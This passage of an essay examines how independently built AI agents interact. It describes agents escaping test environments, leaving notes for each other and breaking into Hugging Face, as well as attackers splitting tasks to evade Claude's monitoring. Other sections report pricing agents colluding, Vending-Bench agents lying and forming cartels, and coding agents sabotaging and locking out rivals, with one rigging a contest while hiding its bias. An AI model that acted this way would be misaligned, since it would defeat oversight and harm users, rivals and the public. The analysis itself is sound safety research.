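OpenAI later replayed the recorded events through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents got out of their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitors, which would make this incident easier to catch. A case from September is better evidence of how well the monitoring works. A model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

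All of these measures rely on OpenAI controlling both ends of the channel. It can rebuild its own software service, read its own models' reasoning and switch off every agent involved. If one company's agent leaves a useful file on a public website and another company's agent finds it, neither company can do all of that.

### How far the case reaches

The events at OpenAI are only a partial example of uncoordinated development. OpenAI ran the evaluations separately and intended the agents to have no contact, but it built all the models and owned the service where they met. The agents also had similar training. OpenAI believes they learned to leave notes for one another because it had trained its models to work in teams with an official tool, and the habit carried over to situations without that tool. Another developer's agents might not look for such notes, or might not trust them.

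Separately built systems might still combine in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, mostly with a model from Anthropic. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them. So the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's training, and agents can coordinate through a public website. But Anderson describes the agents that coordinated as instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so this too was one developer's model working with copies of itself.

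In both cases the testers had also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is a good reason not to expect the same behavior from ordinary products, but it is less reassuring about models whose users can remove the safeguards themselves.

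Agents with different owners can already communicate, sometimes through channels built for that purpose. Fortune (2026) describes spaces on Hugging Face where people can click a button to add their own agent to a group that coordinates through a shared message board. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that he was "not so surprised" by what OpenAI's agents had done, because collaboration between agents is an industry trend.

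### Would one strong model be enough?

If a single model can do everything a dangerous task requires, nobody needs to combine systems to do it. As models improve, this will be true of more tasks, and combination may come to look like a problem that existed only while models were weak.

An experiment by Anthropic gives this objection some support. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. For comparison, other agents independently searched assigned parts of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small units of text that models work in. The independent agents found 21 while processing 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within that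 code, the group found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents roughly 3, which Anthropic considers comparable.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, and Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. That may be too strong, since 12 is more than half of what the independent agents found. The experiment suggests that when a job splits neatly into separate pieces, letting the agents talk adds little beyond the extra work they do. Anderson argues that coordination helps more in real attacks, because many agents can act before the defenders respond and can use one another's findings to decide where to look. All 45 agents ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when systems with different abilities interact.

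Combining models still matters when the strongest model can do a harmful task but refuses. Developers of leading models train them to refuse such tasks and add monitoring. Refusals are the main safeguard on a model that anyone can download, which Anderson considers a serious weakness. A weaker open model may therefore carry out steps that the stronger one would refuse.

Dividing up a task can help an attacker even when every part goes to the same model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used its model Claude in a spying campaign. The group split the work among several Claude agents so that each piece looked harmless. Anderson recounts that Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that the pieces were part of a spying campaign.

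Specialised tools are another reason. However capable a language model is, it needs a laboratory to make a molecule, and it may need a specialist program to predict what the molecule will do. A stronger model makes such tools more useful, because it can work out how to operate and connect them without a person writing the links. In the table above, a better planning system would make the combination more likely to work while leaving three of its own four boxes unchanged.

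People and agents can also lack access to what they need. Companies keep some of their most capable models for internal use or offer them only to selected customers, so everyone else has to rely on combining the models they can get. An agent with every relevant skill may lack an account, a password or an internet connection. The agents at OpenAI ran on very capable models, and much of what they shared on the board was access of this kind.

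If the objection is right about a particular task, that changes which tests can find the danger. Once a single model can do the whole task, its developer can discover this by testing it, provided the tests are good enough. But if a combination of models can do the task a year earlier, no developer will discover that by testing its own model alone.

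## Why might systems trained apart fail to cooperate when they meet?

Separately built systems may fail to work together even when each is good at its job and everybody wants them to cooperate. This is the opposite of what happened on OpenAI's message board, where agents worked together although nobody wanted them to. One simple cause of such failures is that the systems follow different conventions, as when some drivers keep left and others keep right.

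Hammond and colleagues tested whether two language models trained on different driving conventions could make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one on the US rule of giving way to the right and the other on an Indian rule of giving way to the left. A third model described each road scene, and the two models acting as drivers chose what to do. The drivers failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

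The researchers deliberately trained the two drivers on conflicting rules. Each rule works well in its own country, but the pair did far worse together than two models with no such training. Both drivers were versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which was already old in 2025. Their age matters less than it might seem, because a more capable driver that knew only the US rule would get in the way just as often.

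Real car makers would probably notice a difference in traffic law, but training can produce many conventions that nobody wrote down, and those are harder to notice.

### How training produces private conventions

Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine look identical, so two players who both try for the full point will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both choose the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time.

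Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a partner you have never met or trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used the lever game to explain why self-play, a standard training method in which a system practises with copies of itself, handles it badly. Self-play has produced superhuman chess and poker players. In the lever game, the copies happen to match on one of the 1-point levers, are rewarded for it, and soon choose that lever every time. Another developer's copies settle on a different lever in the same way, so both systems score perfectly in training but get nothing when they meet.

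The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they must play cards in the right order using a few hints about colour and number. Partners who practise together learn to give the hints extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left", which misleads anyone who doesn't know the code. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

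The proposed remedy, Other-Play, secretly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the game, such as the nine levers or the colours of the cards, and does so differently for each copy. Always choosing lever 3 then stops working, because one copy's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7. Self-play chooses strategies π₁ and π₂ to maximise their score *J*(π₁, π₂), whereas Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, Other-Play leads to the 0.9 lever.

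Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. They then paired each agent with others trained by the same method.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
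| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard, which encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally mean. On its own, the task helped slightly more than Other-Play did. The agents in the first row came from the same laboratory and learned the same game by the same method, yet they could barely play together. A developer who tested agents only with the partners they trained with would have seen no difference between the four methods.

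Other-Play also helped agents cooperate with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained by the combined method and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

Later methods improve on these results. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents to interpret a partner's moves without assuming a shared code. In three-player Hanabi, its basic version scored 20.52 with familiar partners and 20.41 with unfamiliar ones, while Other-Play scored 23.98 and 17.36. It almost closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners, but scored about three and a half points lower than Other-Play with familiar ones.

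All these methods assume that developers have agreed to use the same one, but developers may not need to agree on much else. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied details of the Other-Play software, as independent teams would, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with unfamiliar partners from the same version and 4.85 with unfamiliar partners from a different one, not a meaningful difference. The test covered only one game and one method, and a single team wrote all the versions. Still, the result suggests that developers could keep their code secret and agree only on a general training rule.

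### Do language models avoid the problem?

Developers rarely train today's language models for one particular game. A model reads a description of the situation and reasons about it, so it could in principle notice that a convention is arbitrary and avoid relying on it.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a short game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game and gain 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess and gain half a point.

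Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. Signalling earns 10 if Bob reads the light as Alice meant it and loses 10 if he reads it the other way. If Bob always guesses, signalling is better on average only if Alice is more than 75% sure that he shares her code, and she has no reason to be that sure about a stranger.

Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but signalled anyway, using "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, said the "natural convention" was that "on" means dog. Several other models turned the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog, which gives Bob no information.

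Playing with a copy of itself did not reliably help a model either. GPT-5.2 originally removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5%, and the model nearly always turned the light on, whatever the animal was. It behaved as if it had a fixed idea of the natural code, although it did not.

More capable models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall when set to reason briefly, but removed it 74% of the time when set to reason at length. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.2, removed it only 11% of the time even when set to reason at length. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe strategy on their own.

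Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs that play the game. Many of the programs matched signals to animals by alphabetical order. Two programs that follow this rule can still disagree if they use different languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

There is also good evidence that language models can coordinate without talking. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) studied focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. For example, two people who must name the same number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. The researchers tested more than 20 models and found that they often matched one another at least as well as people do. But on one of the two sets of questions, people who were trying to coordinate clearly did better than the models,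 partly because some answers stood out for cultural reasons that the models missed. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer brought them up to the human level.

These findings are compatible because models are often good at finding an option that stands out, but worse at noticing when none does. They also struggle when two options stand out for different reasons. In another of Hayler's games, players could match by choosing either the lever that paid slightly more or the one marked with a big red arrow. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while those written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment.

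A shared written principle can help. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid strategies that depend on arbitrary conventions, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast removed the wall and scored the safe 5 points every time. But the same principle lowered scores in a ten-round version, where the models had time to establish a code. GPT-5.2 averaged about 83 points with its copy and Grok about 96 without the principle, but both played safe in every round and scored 50 when given it.

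### When the parties want different agreements

So far, the players have wanted the same thing, but agents that act for different people or companies usually have partly conflicting goals. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive situation. Everyone gains from cooperating, but they disagree about which form of cooperation is best.

Suppose two companies' agents must choose between technical standards X and Y. If both choose X, the first company gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose Y, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

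If each agent insists on its own favourite, their choices never match. They also fail to match if each gives way to the other, so generosity alone does not solve the problem.

The agents might also choose at random. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent's probabilities give the other the same expected payoff from either standard. If the first agent chooses X with probability *p*, the second expects a payoff of 2*p* from choosing X and 3(1 − *p*) from choosing Y. These are equal when *p* is 0.6. By the same reasoning, the second agent chooses X with probability 0.4. Both choose X with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and both choose Y with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so they match 48% of the time. Each agent's expected payoff is 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2.

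Either agreement would give even the less favoured company 2. The mixed equilibrium is so poor because neither agent knows which standard the other expects. If both can see the same coin toss and agree to abide by it, they always match and each gets 2.5 on average.

The coin looks fair here because the companies' positions mirror each other. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, examined a harder version. If both choose X, the first company gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Y, each gets 2. Several reasonable ideas of fairness now give different answers:

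- Maximising the total favours X, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2.
- Looking after whoever gets least favours Y, because 2 is more than 1.
- Maximising the product of the two expected payoffs favours the coin, which gives the companies 3 and 1.5 on average. Their product is 4.5, while X and Y each give 4.

None of these rules favors a particular company, since each would give the same answer if the companies swapped places. Two developers could each train an agent to be fair, and the two agents could still fail to agree.

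### Torges's argument

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group) that AI systems are more likely to fail to cooperate if they are developed independently, and that these failures could be catastrophic if the parties have powerful weapons. A system that fails to reach agreements during training gets less reward, so it learns to get along with counterparts like those it trains with. If another developer's system trained with different counterparts, the two may have learned different rules for which agreements to accept.

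Torges imagines two agents dividing a territory. One makes a final offer, and war follows if the other refuses. An agent that accepts anything is easy to exploit, so training or a deliberate design choice may commit the second agent to rejecting offers it considers unfair, even if they are better than war. If the first agent's idea of a fair offer falls below what the second will accept, they fight.

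People also learn different standards. Torges cites research on a similar game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The average offer was usually 42–48% among students at Western universities, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. There is some evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less with one another, though Torges considers this evidence weak because distrust of strangers could also explain the results.

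Training can also give systems different prior beliefs, the assumptions they hold before they have evidence about a particular opponent. Suppose agent A threatens war unless agent B gives up something worth 10, and B would lose 50 in a war. B should give in if it thinks the chance that A will carry out the threat is above 20%. If A's training leads it to expect B to estimate that chance at 50%, but B's training leads it to estimate 10%, A will make the threat expecting B to give in, and B will refuse, even if both calculate perfectly.

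Greater intelligence would help each agent work out what follows from its rule and beliefs, but it would not necessarily give the agents the same rule or beliefs. Torges gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, where a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would still have had no guarantee of avoiding war. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion, arguing that developers improve systems against tests that do not adapt to what a system does, while cooperation depends on how several adapting parties settle on one arrangement among many.

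Even intelligent agents that first try to agree on a rule for choosing between agreements face another bargaining problem. In the harder game above, maximising the total means choosing X, while protecting whoever gets least means choosing Y. Choosing a rule for choosing the rule is a bargaining problem too. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down".

The argument shows that intelligent agents could fail to agree, but not that they are likely to. The chain of problems ends once both parties accept a common procedure, even one that neither likes best, and they have a strong reason to look for one because they might otherwise get nothing. Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided war without agreeing on a theory of fairness. The danger is greatest if agents have made firm commitments before they meet, because they may be unable to compromise even when they foresee a bad outcome.

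### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues tested part of this argument. In one of their games, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect some coins only by cooperating, and these coins benefited one agent more than the other. Each agent could collect other coins alone. One fairness norm was to maximise the agents' total reward, which meant always collecting the shared coins. Another norm also penalised inequality, so it allowed the less favoured agent to sometimes take a coin for itself.

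Independently trained agents that shared a norm scored 0.82 or 0.95, depending on the norm, on a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best possible result under at least one of the norms). Agents with different norms scored 0.12 in one pairing, but 0.92 when they swapped roles.

The difference probably depends on which agent takes the extra coins. If the less favoured agent's norm entitles it to them and its partner's norm does not, the partner treats taking them as cheating and punishes it. If the agents swap roles, the less favoured one takes nothing extra, so its partner has nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing partners that were only following a different fair norm. Different norms therefore don't always cause failure, and a test of only one arrangement of the roles could have missed the problem.

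The researchers then built agents that could follow either norm and would switch when they noticed a partner following the other one. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. In a simpler repeated game, agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable norm in common.

But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's preferred norm. Each developer may therefore want its own agents to be stubborn and other developers' agents to be flexible. If every developer acts on this, all the agents will be stubborn, and they can again fail to cooperate when their preferred norms differ.

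These were small agents from 2021 that could not talk, and the researchers gave them accurate knowledge of each other's payoffs. More capable agents could negotiate, but each might also have to work out what the other wants while the other has reasons to hide it.

### Can they talk their way to agreement?

If agents share a goal, communication should solve most of the problem. Hammond and colleagues point out that one agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since nobody gains by lying. They expect failures between agents with the same goal to become rarer as AI improves, except where there is no time to talk or communicating takes too many resources.

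To cooperate, agents must also understand one another. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 language models mazes to solve through free conversation. Two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. Most models did markedly worse with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents did not immediately notice the mistake.

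More capable models tended to do better, with exceptions. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, stating where the agents were and asking for the information it lacked. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini left most of this unclear. Much of the lost performance returned when a stronger model sent the first few messages before a weaker one took over. For agents with shared goals, this supports the reply that the failures come largely from skills developers can improve.

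Communication helps less when the agents' goals differ. In the game of the two standards, the agents could talk and agree to toss a coin. But if the first agent irrevocably announces that it will choose X, the second gets 2 if it also chooses X and nothing if it chooses Y. Each agent therefore gains by committing first, and if each commits to the standard it prefers before hearing from the other, both get nothing.

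Torges accepts that many advanced systems may be reasonable enough to think through a fair rule together, but doubts that training will necessarily favour this. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about fairness and compromise, which makes them more likely to reason this way than Stastny's small agents were. It is unclear how far an agent would still do so if its principal told it to get the best possible deal.

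### Will the systems be alike anyway?

A handful of companies build the leading models, training them with similar methods on much of the same text, so the models may share enough conventions to cooperate. But Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family match each other's choices considerably more often than models from different families do.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the case most favourable to cooperation, in which both players are copies of one model and know it. Its games included the one with payoffs of 3 and 2, where the equilibrium benchmark is 1.2 each. It scored results on a scale from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the equilibrium benchmark. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna also beat the benchmark almost everywhere, but it scored only about 0.5 to 0.6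 in three types, including the one where players prefer different agreements.

Several smaller models did far worse than chance in games of that type. Gemma 4 e4B, for example, scored −0.88. Two copies that each choose the option that suits them will always mismatch, because different options suit them. Similarity also hurts when the players need to do different things. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that met at a narrow passage and got stuck because each kept trying to let the other go first.

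Models from different companies are less alike than copies of one model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several providers and generations and found that they became similar in competitive play but differed in how they cooperated. Even Hu's first group of Hanabi agents, which had nearly everything in common, developed incompatible codes. Similarity therefore gives some protection against failed cooperation where an obvious choice exists, but much less where training settles the choice by accident. It also makes the systems more likely to fail together.

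### Can trial and error make them compatible?

Developers might also fix incompatibilities as they appear. Torges describes how two companies could release early systems that interact badly, adjust them until they work together, and carry the improvement over to more powerful versions, without understanding the underlying problem. How well this would work depends on how quickly and smoothly AI advances.

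This is probably the best reply for everyday tasks. If one company's delivery robot keeps blocking another's, both companies lose money, but they can see the problem and try again. Agents can also do some of the adjusting themselves, as the copies of GPT-5.2 and Grok did when they had ten rounds to develop a code.

The method works only if failures are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive. Two systems that manage a military crisis may never have had a similar encounter, and their compatibility in routine dealings is weak evidence of how they would respond to a threat. Each new release could also reintroduce an incompatibility that earlier versions had overcome.

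Repetition can even make bargaining harder. If the two agents expect to choose between standards X and Y many times, each has a reason to hold out for its favourite in the early rounds, because getting nothing for a few rounds may be worth it if the other eventually gives in. Torges notes that developers are in the same position when they release successive systems, since each may put up with some failures now in the hope that the other will adapt.

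## What has been observed when automated systems meet?

Competing firms' programs have traded with one another in financial markets for decades, so trial and error has had the longest time to work there. The firms keep their programs secret and nobody tests them all together, but exchanges record every trade, and those records show what separately built systems do when they meet.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

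On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and recovered most of them within the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of their report.

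Investors were already nervous on 6 May about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 pm in New York, standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a heavily traded contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55% since the morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. The company had made a sale at least this large within the past year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

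High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and hold few contracts at any time, probably bought the first contracts the fund's program sold. They soon started selling, increasingly to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can grow out of control. Suppose each contract the fund sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in the same minute, as fast traders pass it around. The program then sells an extra 0.09*m* contracts in the next minute. The sales level off if *m* is below about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09) and keep growing if it is above that, as the two Amazon sellers' prices did. The company could not have found *m* by testing its program alone, because *m* depends on how other firms' programs trade.

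Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their holdings rose by only about 200. Standing offers to buy fell below 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7% in those 15 seconds. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

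By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after sharp price moves, so that staff could check what was happening. This is a sensible precaution for one firm, but so many systems paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

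Pauses therefore both helped and hurt. The exchange's pause helped by stopping both buyers and sellers, but a firm that paused its own system did harm by withdrawing its offers while trading continued.

### The dispute over the cause

In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea does not establish that he caused the crash. The National reports that he was sentenced to one year of home incarceration.

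Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the order records to the millisecond in *The Flash Crash* (2016) and concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and they found little or no relationship between order imbalances of that kind and later price movements. They judged the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. Eric Hunsader of the market data firm Nanex compared the crash to a cake recipe in which Sarao was "a pinch of salt" (Fortune, 2016).

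The fund's role is also debatable. By the regulators' figures, its program sold about 35,000 of the more than 80,000 contracts that long-term sellers sold between 2:32 and 2:45, so most of that selling came from others. Another study, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The regulators drew partly on an early version of this study, so the two accounts are not independent.

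Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began to arrive late just as the crash started. Prices recovered soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the reporting system began to label those trades as late. Stale prices may have frightened traders away, or heavy trading may have slowed the reports. The regulators did not think delays were the main cause of the crash.

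Nobody can rerun the day to find out because analysts do not have the programs that were trading, as Aldrich and colleagues point out. The records are much better evidence that separate programs can disrupt a market while working as designed than that any particular program mattered most. The disruption was brief, partly because an exchange could stop every program at once.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

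A harmful interaction can also last for years without an obvious failure. Around 2017, software that learns to set prices became widely available to German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on the stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

No public record shows which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in pricing behavior. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the team looked for sudden changes in how often each station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified,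 and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy such software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. To account for this, the researchers predicted whether each station had adopted the software based on how many other stations of its brand had. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters might help its stations pay for new technology regardless of local conditions.

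They found that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% overall, but had no such effect at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had. At that rate, a margin of 10 cents a litre would become nearly 14 cents. An earlier working paper by Assad put the increase lower, at 9% overall for stations with competitors and 28% for two-station markets where both had adopted. It also found no change in margins when only one of the two stations adopted.

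A developer who tested the software at one station, against a rival that set prices by hand, would therefore have seen no harm to customers.

Once every station in a market had adopted automated pricing, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own. These fast responses can keep prices high by making cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €1,800 a day until its rival reacts, and then a week-long price war leaves each with €400 a day. Each station loses €4,200 in the war. If the rival takes six days to react, the station that cut first gains €4,800 before the war and comes out ahead. If the rival reacts within an hour, that station gains only about €33 before the war starts.

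Programs can learn to collude, that is, to cooperate where the public needs them to compete, without being instructed to. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes an experiment with two copies of a simple learning algorithm in a simulated market. Each copy learned by trial and error to answer a price cut with a far larger one, and the threat kept both prices high. Aaron Roth, who has researched rules to prevent high prices, says in the article that it is hard to work out what to prohibit.

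Nobody knows whether competing stations in the German study used different software or bought the same product, so the study may not show how separately built systems interact. If the stations bought the same product, its vendor could collect data from all of them and coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software to find out. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software company.

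### Language models in a pricing game

Language models can reach similar results much faster. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit.

In such a game, each seller has a strong reason to undercut the others. Suppose three agents charge 15 and share the customers equally, so that each earns 5 per sale on a third of the sales. If one of them drops its price to 14.99, it earns 4.99 per sale on all of the sales, almost three times as much in total. If they all keep undercutting each other, prices fall towards the cost of 10. But when the game has many rounds, the agents may work out that they would all earn more by not undercutting.

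When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices don't prove it. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed hard, though that price would be close to 10. The sign of collusion is a price that stays well above cost, and Anthropic gives no figure for this. Still, the first version of the game leaves little doubt that the agents were willing to collude. In the second version, a regulator who only searched the agents' messages would find no agreement.

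Anderson describes similar behaviour in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. So a developer can sometimes remove harmful behaviour towards others by changing only its own model, provided it has tested that model alongside other agents.

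### Copies make the same choices

Anthropic also found that copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have a vast number of options. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

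Agents that all behave the same way can overwhelm a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Frequent requests are a reasonable tactic when an agent is alone or the others send few requests, but they fail when every agent sends them.

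In a repeated game where agents could gain by cooperating, all of them settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. These results provide some evidence that agents could fail in correlated ways, a worry that until now rested mainly on the fact that many agents share an underlying model. Anthropic expects even the more varied agents in ordinary use to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

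### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It instructed three copies of the same model to each rewrite a piece of server software in a different programming language. The copies shared the machine that held the software, but they started with no information about each other. Anthropic watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

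None of the instructions was harmful, but at most one agent could succeed. Each agent found that something kept undoing its work. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's, and some of the sabotage code could copy itself.

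Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds of ending: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, all three accepted a truce, or they never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement. Bai (2026), in the Italian news report *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice*, puts the share that ended by force at about 60% for these two models.

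The truces often began when an agent realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not attacking it. Agents then apologised in notes attached to their code, removed the sabotage and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In many runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. If people had depended on the system, the lockout might have done damage before the agent reversed it.

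A truce among agents may also fail to serve the users they work for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which programming language made the software run best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be picking a convenient one. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set. The agents couldn't follow every user's instructions, but the users might have preferred to decide whose to drop.

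The set-up made all this easier because the agents had enough control over the machine to shut one another out. Companies rarely give an outsider's agent that much control. Ordinary access limits would have prevented much of the sabotage but would not have resolved the conflict.

### Agents of Chaos

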